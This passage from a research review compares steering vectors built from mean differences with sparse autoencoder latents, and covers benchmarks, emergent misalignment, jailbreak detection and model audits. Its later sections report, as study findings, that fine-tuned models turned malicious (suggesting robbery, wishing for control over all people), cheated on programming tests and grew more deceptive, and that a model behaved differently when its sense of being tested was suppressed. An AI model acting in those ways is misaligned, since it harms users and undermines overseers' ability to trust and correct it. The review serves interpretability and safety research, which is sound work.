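The unwanted parts remain but make up a smaller share. In the earlier example, where the mean difference has parts of length 4, 3 and 2 at right angles, choosing only the first latent with m = 10 changes the lengths to 40, 3 and 2 and raises the cosine with that latent's direction from 0.74 to 0.996. For large m, SDCV is therefore almost the same as decoding S alone. The score can also favour differences in style, because a difference that appears in every example has low variance.

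On Llama 3.1 8B, Zhao and colleagues measured how many percentage points steering added to the share of outputs that showed the desired behaviour.

| Concept | Mean difference | With SDCV |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 18 | 24 |
| Corrigibility | 28 | 30 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 12 | 18 |
| Amazon reviews | 38 | 44 |
| Political speech | 20 | 36 |
| Twitter sentiment | −2 | 2 |

SDCV did better on all six concepts, but each test had only 50 prompts, so a gain of 6 points means three more successes. For this model, the search also covered seven values of k and five of m, so there were 35 versions of each SDCV vector and only one ordinary mean difference. With 50 prompts, a success rate of 20% has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 35 equally good and independent versions would look about 12 points better than it really was. Versions tested on the same prompts are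 not independent, so the real bias would be smaller, but it could still account for most of these gains if the search used the test prompts.

Two other results suggest that the choice of latents matters. In a separate test on emotions, SDCV consistently improved the direction from a linear classifier across values of k and m. As Zhao and colleagues amplified the latents outside the top k, success generally fell, but in some cases it hardly changed. They suggest that some relevant latents had ended up among those they call noisy, and that m acts partly as a tuning setting.

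### Fitting a vector to a latent's effects

Filtering selects latents but still relies on their decoder directions, which may not produce the expected text. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, instead look for a steering vector that makes the model write text in which a chosen latent is active.

They first measure what a steering vector does. They steer the base version of Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, generate many short texts with it, and run those texts back through the model to see which latents are active. The vector's effect on each latent is the latent's average activation on these texts minus its average on unsteered texts. In one example they selected, a latent responds to months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with its decoder direction produces the digits of years, which usually come after the month,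 rather than months themselves.

They repeat this for 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger dictionary, and fit a linear formula that predicts the effects y of any vector v:

y = vM + c

M is a matrix with one column Mⱼ for each latent j, and c contains the effects that the formula predicts whatever the direction of v. To target latent j, they use:

v = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − Mc/‖Mc‖

The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on latent j. The second is meant to counteract the general side effects of steering. The method is called SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS).

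The formula accounts indirectly for what v does to the other latents, because Chalnev and colleagues set the strength of each of the 50,000 vectors so that all of them raised the model's prediction error by the same amount. A vector that disturbed many latents therefore got a low strength, and its measured effect on latent j was small. Chalnev and colleagues also tried to solve for a vector that would raise latent j and leave the rest unchanged, but the resulting vectors scored 0.120 on average, against 0.360 for the simpler formula.

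These scores come from nine topics, such as anger, love and London. The steered model continues the words "I think", and GPT-4o mini rates the text for coherence and for how well it matches the topic. The score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled to between 0 and 1, at each method's best steering strength.

Soo and colleagues combine this method with the latent-space mean difference in feature-guided activation additions (FGAA). They filter the latents and replace the single target latent j with all the latents they kept, weighted by Δzᵢ. They then turn these into a steering vector using the fitted matrix instead of the decoder. The table gives their averages over the same nine topics. Chalnev and colleagues had reported averages within 0.02 of these for the first three methods.

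| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| One latent, decoder direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| One latent, fitted vector (SAE-TS) | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Several latents, fitted vector (FGAA) | 0.470 | 0.398 |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting the vector. On the 2B model, replacing a latent's decoder direction with the fitted vector raised the score by 0.225, and targeting several latents raised it by another 0.105. On the 9B model, the gains were 0.120 and 0.051. The mean difference beat the decoder direction on both models, as in AxBench, so how researchers turn a latent into a vector can matter more than whether they start from a latent or a mean difference.

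The scores behind the average vary widely by topic. For London, the mean difference scored only 0.033 on the 2B model, while SAE-TS scored 0.557 and FGAA 0.519. On the 9B model, the mean difference was the best of the four methods for anger, Christianity and conspiracy theories, and FGAA was best on only four of the nine topics.

The second term in the SAE-TS formula may have helped for a reason unrelated to the target. Steering with that term alone raised the coherence rating from 0.64 to 0.72. Chalnev and colleagues noticed that it also made the model use more proper nouns, and suspected that the judge might prefer them. This increase would raise the product of the two ratings by only about an eighth, so it cannot explain the whole gap. A researcher could also subtract the same term from a mean difference, but neither paper reports doing so.

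FGAA also had more settings to tune. Soo and colleagues tried every n₁ from 1 to 8 for each topic, using 30 texts per value. They then generated 100 texts for the main comparison, which limits the advantage from an n₁ that scored well by chance. For anger on the 9B model, the best n₁ was 1, so FGAA and SAE-TS used the same vector. Their scores still differed (0.212 and 0.236), which gives an idea of the random variation on one topic. FGAA's average lead over SAE-TS on the 2B model is too large to come from variation of this size, but some of it may come from choosing n₁ separately for each topic.

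The FGAA vectors resemble the SAE-TS vectors much more than the mean differences they were supposed to refine. Their average cosine with SAE-TS was 0.89 on the 2B model and 0.93 on the 9B model, compared with 0.23 and 0.26 for the mean difference. Part of the similarity to SAE-TS is automatic, because both formulas subtract the same second term, which would give a cosine of 0.5 even if the other terms were all at right angles. Even so, the largest latent or two probably determine most of an FGAA vector.

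The mean difference was also computed from little data. The published examples for love and conspiracy theories are ten short texts per side, including the single words "Love" and "Hate". As in Anthropic's informal comparison, such small sets favour methods restricted to a few latents.

All four methods damaged other abilities. On the 2B model, MMLU accuracy stayed close to normal at strengths below 50 and fell sharply between 50 and 150. The best strength for steering toward love on that model was 80, so the highest steering scores can come at strengths where the model has already lost some of its knowledge.

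### Choosing latents by divergence

The other filters score each latent separately. Morise instead chooses latents by how much adding them would make the model's activations resemble those in a target dataset. The method, DESSIRT, records only whether a latent is on or off. If latent i is on for a share pᵢ of the target activations and a share qᵢ of the current ones, it contributes:

jᵢ = H((pᵢ + qᵢ)/2) − H(pᵢ)/2 − H(qᵢ)/2, where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

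This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With base-2 logarithms, it is the number of bits of information that the latent's state gives about which of the two datasets an activation came from. A latent that is on for 50% of one dataset and 10% of the other contributes about 0.15 bits. Steering should reduce the sum of these contributions over all latents.

Morise then estimates how adding a vector v would change each share. The estimated change is proportional to qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)(uᵢ·v), so for the same uᵢ·v, a latent that is on half the time responds about 25 times as much as one that is on 1% of the time. The formula uses the encoder vector without adding βᵢ again, and the changes can be negative, so it avoids both problems with passing a steering vector through the encoder.

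The algorithm starts with no latents. For each candidate, it calculates the best amount to add and how much that would reduce the total divergence, given the latents already chosen. It adds the best candidate, recalculates all the amounts and repeats. A budget excludes candidates that would move the activations too far from a broader set of texts. The algorithm can choose a latent for its effect on other latents, even if the chosen latent differs little between the datasets. In a simplified version for resisting jailbreaks, six of the ten most influential latents responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", and the other four responded to unsafe content, compliance or refusal.

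In the main experiment, the model is steered to write a particular kind of question about a topic. Another language model, Qwen3.6-27B, judges the questions on 200 topics. The table shows the percentage of questions that were of the intended kind for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Each figure is the best result with an average format rating of at least 4.9 out of 5.

| Question about | DESSIRT, layer 20 | SDCV, layer 20 | DESSIRT, layer 31 | SDCV, layer 31 | Prompting |
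|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 79.0 | 75.5 | 80.0 | 78.0 | 97.5 |
| Causes | 95.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Scope | 64.0 | 75.5 | 92.5 | 59.5 | 25.5 |
| Consequences | 95.5 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
| Implementation | 99.5 | 97.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 75.0 |
| Evidence | 76.0 | 85.5 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 91.0 |
| Alternatives | 96.5 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 91.0 |

At layer 20, DESSIRT averages 86.5% and SDCV 85.8%, so the new criterion has almost no overall advantage. At layer 31 the averages are 94.6% and 88.4%, but questions about scope account for three-quarters of the difference. Many of the other gaps are only one to three points, which could be chance with 200 topics. DESSIRT was also tried with two budgets, and Morise reports the best result across budgets and strengths, selected on the test topics themselves.

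The results on Llama 3.1 8B are more favourable to DESSIRT, which beat SDCV by 85.0% to 49.0% on evidence and by 89.5% to 57.0% on alternatives, but lost by 49.5% to 72.5% on scope. Two budgets are unlikely to explain gaps of over 30 points. However, the experiment compares two ways of choosing latents without including an ordinary mean difference, so it doesn't test whether either improves on the vector they are meant to replace.

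The jailbreak test left little room for improvement. On 100 prompts, the simplified version of DESSIRT scored 4.86 out of 5 for harmlessness, while the unsteered model and all the other methods scored between 4.47 and 4.79.

### Noise, tuning or several latents

The three-task comparison by Liu and colleagues is the experiment that comes closest to isolating the effect of filtering. One of their four ranking methods keeps the latents with the largest changes in average value and decodes them. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for this method and for the ordinary mean difference.

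| Task | Llama 2 7B, mean difference | Llama 2 7B, filtered latents | Gemma 2 2B, mean difference | Gemma 2 2B, filtered latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge conflicts | 63.6 | 68.5 | 60.3 | 58.5 |
| Sentiment | 45.0 | 59.7 | 42.5 | 46.9 |
| Toxicity | 67.9 | 80.8 | 70.8 | 73.8 |

Filtering helped in five of the six comparisons and required no fitted matrix. The gains on Llama's sentiment and toxicity tasks are too large to be chance, since the standard deviation over five runs was about one point. But the two vectors differ in more than the filter. Liu and colleagues weight each latent by its average value on the side where it is more active, rather than by the change between the sides. Their method also has an extra setting, the number of latents. The lower fluency on Llama may again reflect stronger steering.

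Removing noise may therefore explain part of the gains. The jailbreak study supports this, since dropping its statistical filter worsened the trade-off between safety and damage. Using several latents also helps in some cases, but FGAA needed at most eight, and a single latent was enough for anger on the 9B model. The fitted matrix, which is neither a filter nor a way of adding latents, made the largest difference of any single step.

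It is still unclear how much of the filtered vectors' advantage comes from tuning, because these studies gave them settings that the mean difference did not have. A fairer test would try as many versions of the mean difference, for example by computing it from different tokens or subsets of the examples, and choose the best version of every method on separate prompts. Passing the unfiltered latent-space difference through the fitted matrix would also show how much of FGAA's advantage depends on its filters.

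## Case studies with known and unknown concepts

The benchmarks and task tests all started from an already named concept, such as baseball or lowercase text, so they couldn't measure how useful a dictionary is when nobody knows what to look for. The evidence on this comes mostly from case studies of a single model or behaviour. In two 2025 case studies of a model's character, researchers at Anthropic started with named traits and computed mean differences, while researchers at OpenAI started with unexplained behaviour and searched a dictionary for its cause.

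### Starting from a named trait

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) automates the contrastive method for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the user only has to describe the trait in plain language, and the procedure extracts the matching activations. The persona vector is the mean difference between activations with and without the trait. Subtracting it suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has changed a model's character in unwanted ways. Developers can also use the vector to monitor the trait.

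This removes most of the work of writing contrastive pairs, but someone still has to name the trait. A later project took its names from the Big Five, a standard model that psychologists developed to describe human personality, and computed ten vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions. If fine-tuning changed a model in a direction at right angles to all ten vectors, someone monitoring only those vectors would not detect the change.

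### Starting from an unexplained behaviour

The OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), examined emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it malicious in general. Earlier researchers had produced the effect in GPT-4o by training it on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also produced it with wrong advice on health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for ways to make money quickly by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Contrastive pairs about car maintenance would probably not have revealed the cause.

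Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the base version of GPT-4o. They then ran 44 prompts that tend to reveal misalignment through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, and measured how much each latent's average activation rose. They averaged the increases over nine fine-tuned models and kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases.

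Next, they steered the original GPT-4o with each of these latents at one fixed strength. A grader model rated the malice of each answer from 1 to 5, and the misalignment score was the share of answers rated 4 or 5. For the 40 latents with the strongest effect, they tried 15 strengths and used the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. They studied the best ten latents in detail.

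The most effective latent activates on speech by morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues call it the toxic persona latent. It also activates on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character without rules, and distinguishes them from other jailbreak prompts with an AUROC of 0.93. When they steered the original GPT-4o with this latent and prompted it for one wish, its response was a wish for unlimited control over the lives of all people. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice and descriptions of what not to do.

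The scores for the original model are probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues chose the latents by their effect on the same 44 prompts. The suppression results are better evidence, since suppressing the latents worked on several models trained on different bad advice.

The ten latents had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona latent increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a satire latent increased factual errors. No fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour matched the effects of any single latent. "Misalignment" therefore covered several changes, and a direction computed from examples of misalignment in general would have mixed them.

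The toxic persona latent also revealed changes that the misalignment score missed. It became more active when only 5% of the training data was wrong, even though the score was still zero. In another experiment, GPT-4o learned to cheat on programming tests. Its score was also zero, but the latent was again more active, and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

### What a mean difference could have found

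A contrastive direction requires two sets of activations, which here come from the fine-tuned and original models. Someone could average each model's activations on the same prompts and subtract one average from the other, without naming any concept. The resulting direction would combine all the latent changes that Wang and colleagues ranked.

In a similar concurrent study, summarised by Wang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues took the mean difference between a misaligned model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models made them more aligned. Soligo and colleagues also used this method to find vectors for specific kinds of misalignment. The mean difference could therefore find a direction that controlled the behaviour, and the sparse autoencoder mainly helped by breaking the change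 into parts that people could interpret.

Those parts can be hard to identify from the vector alone. Suppose training on bad car advice raises the toxic persona latent by 3, a sarcasm latent by 2 and a car latent by 4, and the three latents' directions are orthogonal unit vectors. The mean difference then has a length of √(9 + 4 + 16), or 5.39. Its largest component is along the car direction, and its cosine with the toxic persona direction is only 0.56. Averaging over nine models helps if the other eight have learned about unrelated subjects. The nine subject components then shrink to a combined length of 1.33, and the cosine rises to 0.78. The average mostly represents what the models have in common, but it still combines the toxic persona with sarcasm.

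Ordinary text also supported the idea that a persona was responsible. OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" after training that rewarded wrong answers. A researcher who read this could have written contrastive pairs for the persona, but those pairs might not have led to the latents for sarcasm or understatement.

The search for latents also relied on prompts already known to bring out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using 100 examples from each training set. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100. Two of the ten latents fell outside the top 1,000. Someone reading the descriptions of the top 100 would have found the main candidates, but would still have needed to test the model's behaviour to confirm them.

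Wang and colleagues write that they made faster progress with sparse autoencoders than with simpler representation engineering, but the main text gives no scores for the simpler methods. They also acknowledge that this was a relatively easy case because the behaviour was known and easy to reproduce, the fine-tuning was brief, and misalignment was probably one of its largest effects.

### The argument for discovery

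Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that the difference between known and unknown concepts explains why results with sparse autoencoders look inconsistent. Simpler methods have won on tasks where the concept is an input, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs or trying to make a model less sycophantic. Sparse autoencoders have done well on tasks where the concept is an output, such as finding which properties of a headline predict how many people click on it. The answer might be surprise, a familiar concept that is still "unknown" in their sense if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance.

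One of their two main examples is a study that trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that predicted an outcome such as clicks, and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful. In the other example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet about a carrot and a rabbit. A latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

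Peng and colleagues also explain why an imperfect dictionary can be good enough for discovery. If a latent for protests misses half of the headlines about protests, a researcher can still learn from it that protests might matter. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the idea. But someone who uses the same latent to detect protests will miss half of the headlines about them.

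Once the dictionary has revealed an unknown concept, though, the researcher can steer by collecting examples and computing a mean difference, or by mentioning the concept in a prompt. One could therefore accept the whole argument and still steer with a contrastive direction. The headline study did not involve steering, and the couplet study used interventions only to confirm an explanation.

The other half of the argument, that sparse autoencoders do worse on known concepts, has also become less certain. Peng and colleagues rely on AxBench for steering, though they don't rule out good results with sparse autoencoders on known concepts. In several later task tests, sets of latents did better than the mean difference.

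One of their explanations also applies better to detection than to steering. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which puts a detector that uses only the latents at a disadvantage, but steering by adding a decoder direction doesn't remove any information from the activation.

### Google DeepMind's tests on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, a known concept of practical importance. They expected that a classifier using only a few latents would ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new kinds of prompts. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested them on 3,850 others that came from different datasets and included new jailbreaks.

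A linear classifier on activations from layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B achieved a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. No single latent fitted even the training data well. Classifiers using about 20 latents did well on the kinds of prompt used in training but clearly worse on the new ones, although the team had predicted the opposite. Training the sparse autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

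Smith and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the reconstructed activations. With the original Gemma Scope dictionary, the classifier's performance fell by 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on new ones. The reconstruction error therefore contained some of the information the classifier needed for new prompts.

The team suggests that harmful intent may not be a simple concept for the model, or that the dictionary may lack the latents needed to represent it. The dictionary may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as real ones, in which case using a small set of latents would not favour the real ones. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, partly because of these results and partly because others had found similar problems with detection, unlearning and steering.

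These results are stronger evidence about detection than about steering. In AxBench, the linear classifier was also an excellent detector but was the worst at steering. In the jailbreak study by Assogba and colleagues, steering with latents from the same layer of the same model improved safety, so a dictionary can be useful against jailbreaks even if it has no good latent for harmful intent.

The team's one success with latents was discovering a flaw in its datasets. Among the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts, one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by detecting question marks. The team corrected this and other differences in format before the main test, which probably helped the linear classifier too.

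### Baselines for discovery

Researchers can make discoveries of this kind without a dictionary. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) used latents to find accidental patterns and low-quality data, but simple baselines gave similar results. One baseline, as Smith and colleagues describe it, is to run a linear classifier over a large body of text and read the passages it scores highest. A mean difference could be interpreted the same way, but if the vector combines the concepts of cars, malice and sarcasm, the passages may have no obvious theme.

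In one auditing exercise, several teams had to find a problem that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. Some used latents to find it and trace it to the training data. But Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the exercise, later wrote that searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline. He concluded that the task was easier than it had seemed.

A dictionary may also lack the concept that matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. These figures may not carry over to language models, but they show that a dictionary can reconstruct data well and still miss most of the features. A model may therefore have a problem even if a search of the dictionary finds nothing suspicious.

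Case studies are weak evidence of how often these methods work. The introduction to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* notes that several earlier successes each came from a detailed study of a single example, with baselines of varying quality. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that promising results for sparse autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong baseline. Researchers are also more likely to write up a search that found a toxic persona than one that found nothing.

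A better test would hide different behaviours in many models. Some teams would get a dictionary, and others would get the mean differences in activations between the original and altered models, plus the passages whose activations lie furthest along those differences. The score would be how often each team named the hidden behaviour. A second test could give all teams the correct name and compare how well their directions suppressed the behaviour on new prompts.

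### Known concepts without clean examples

The division between known and unknown concepts leaves out an intermediate case, in which researchers can name a concept but can't collect examples that isolate it. Marks considers this case more important than discovering unexpected problems, which he estimates makes up about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. His example is a model whose answers may reflect either its estimate of what is correct or its estimate of what people believe is correct. If the two agree in all the available data, contrastive pairs from that data can't separate them.

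A dictionary might have separate latents for the two motives, because its training data is much broader than the task data. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that had learned to rely on gender when identifying people's professions from short biographies. They removed gender-related latents without any examples that separated gender from profession.

Here too, a simpler method worked well: deleting gendered words from the biographies. Marks says this makes him less confident that the latent-based method will work on harder cases. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the problem would come up often in practice, since people who have the resources to do interpretability research can usually create better data.

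### Laboratory use of both methods

AI companies now use these tools to test new models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports its tests of the model, lists sparse autoencoder latents among its practical tools for investigating behaviour. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic combined the two methods by using contrastive pairs for preset concepts, such as reward hacking and deception, to obtain the latents it monitored during training. This approach covers only concepts that someone has already named.

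Even when steering works, it can be unclear which concept a direction represents. The blogger thezvi's post *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes an experiment from that model's system card in which Anthropic suppressed representations of being tested. The model then cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions. It may behave worse when it represents a situation as real, or its representation of being tested may be part of how it detects misuse. If the model doesn't represent testing and misuse separately, the same ambiguity would remain whether the direction came from contrastive examples or a sparse autoencoder.

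Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also from 2026, comes closest to using both kinds of direction on one problem, the model's destructive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary, lists latents for "avoiding suspicion" and for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing. Anthropic also used contrastive vectors for named emotions. According to *Section 4b*, another summary of the card, it steered the model with these vectors and separately amplified a latent for transgressive behaviour. The vectors and the latents represented different concepts, so the experiments don't show which method would steer better towards the same concept.
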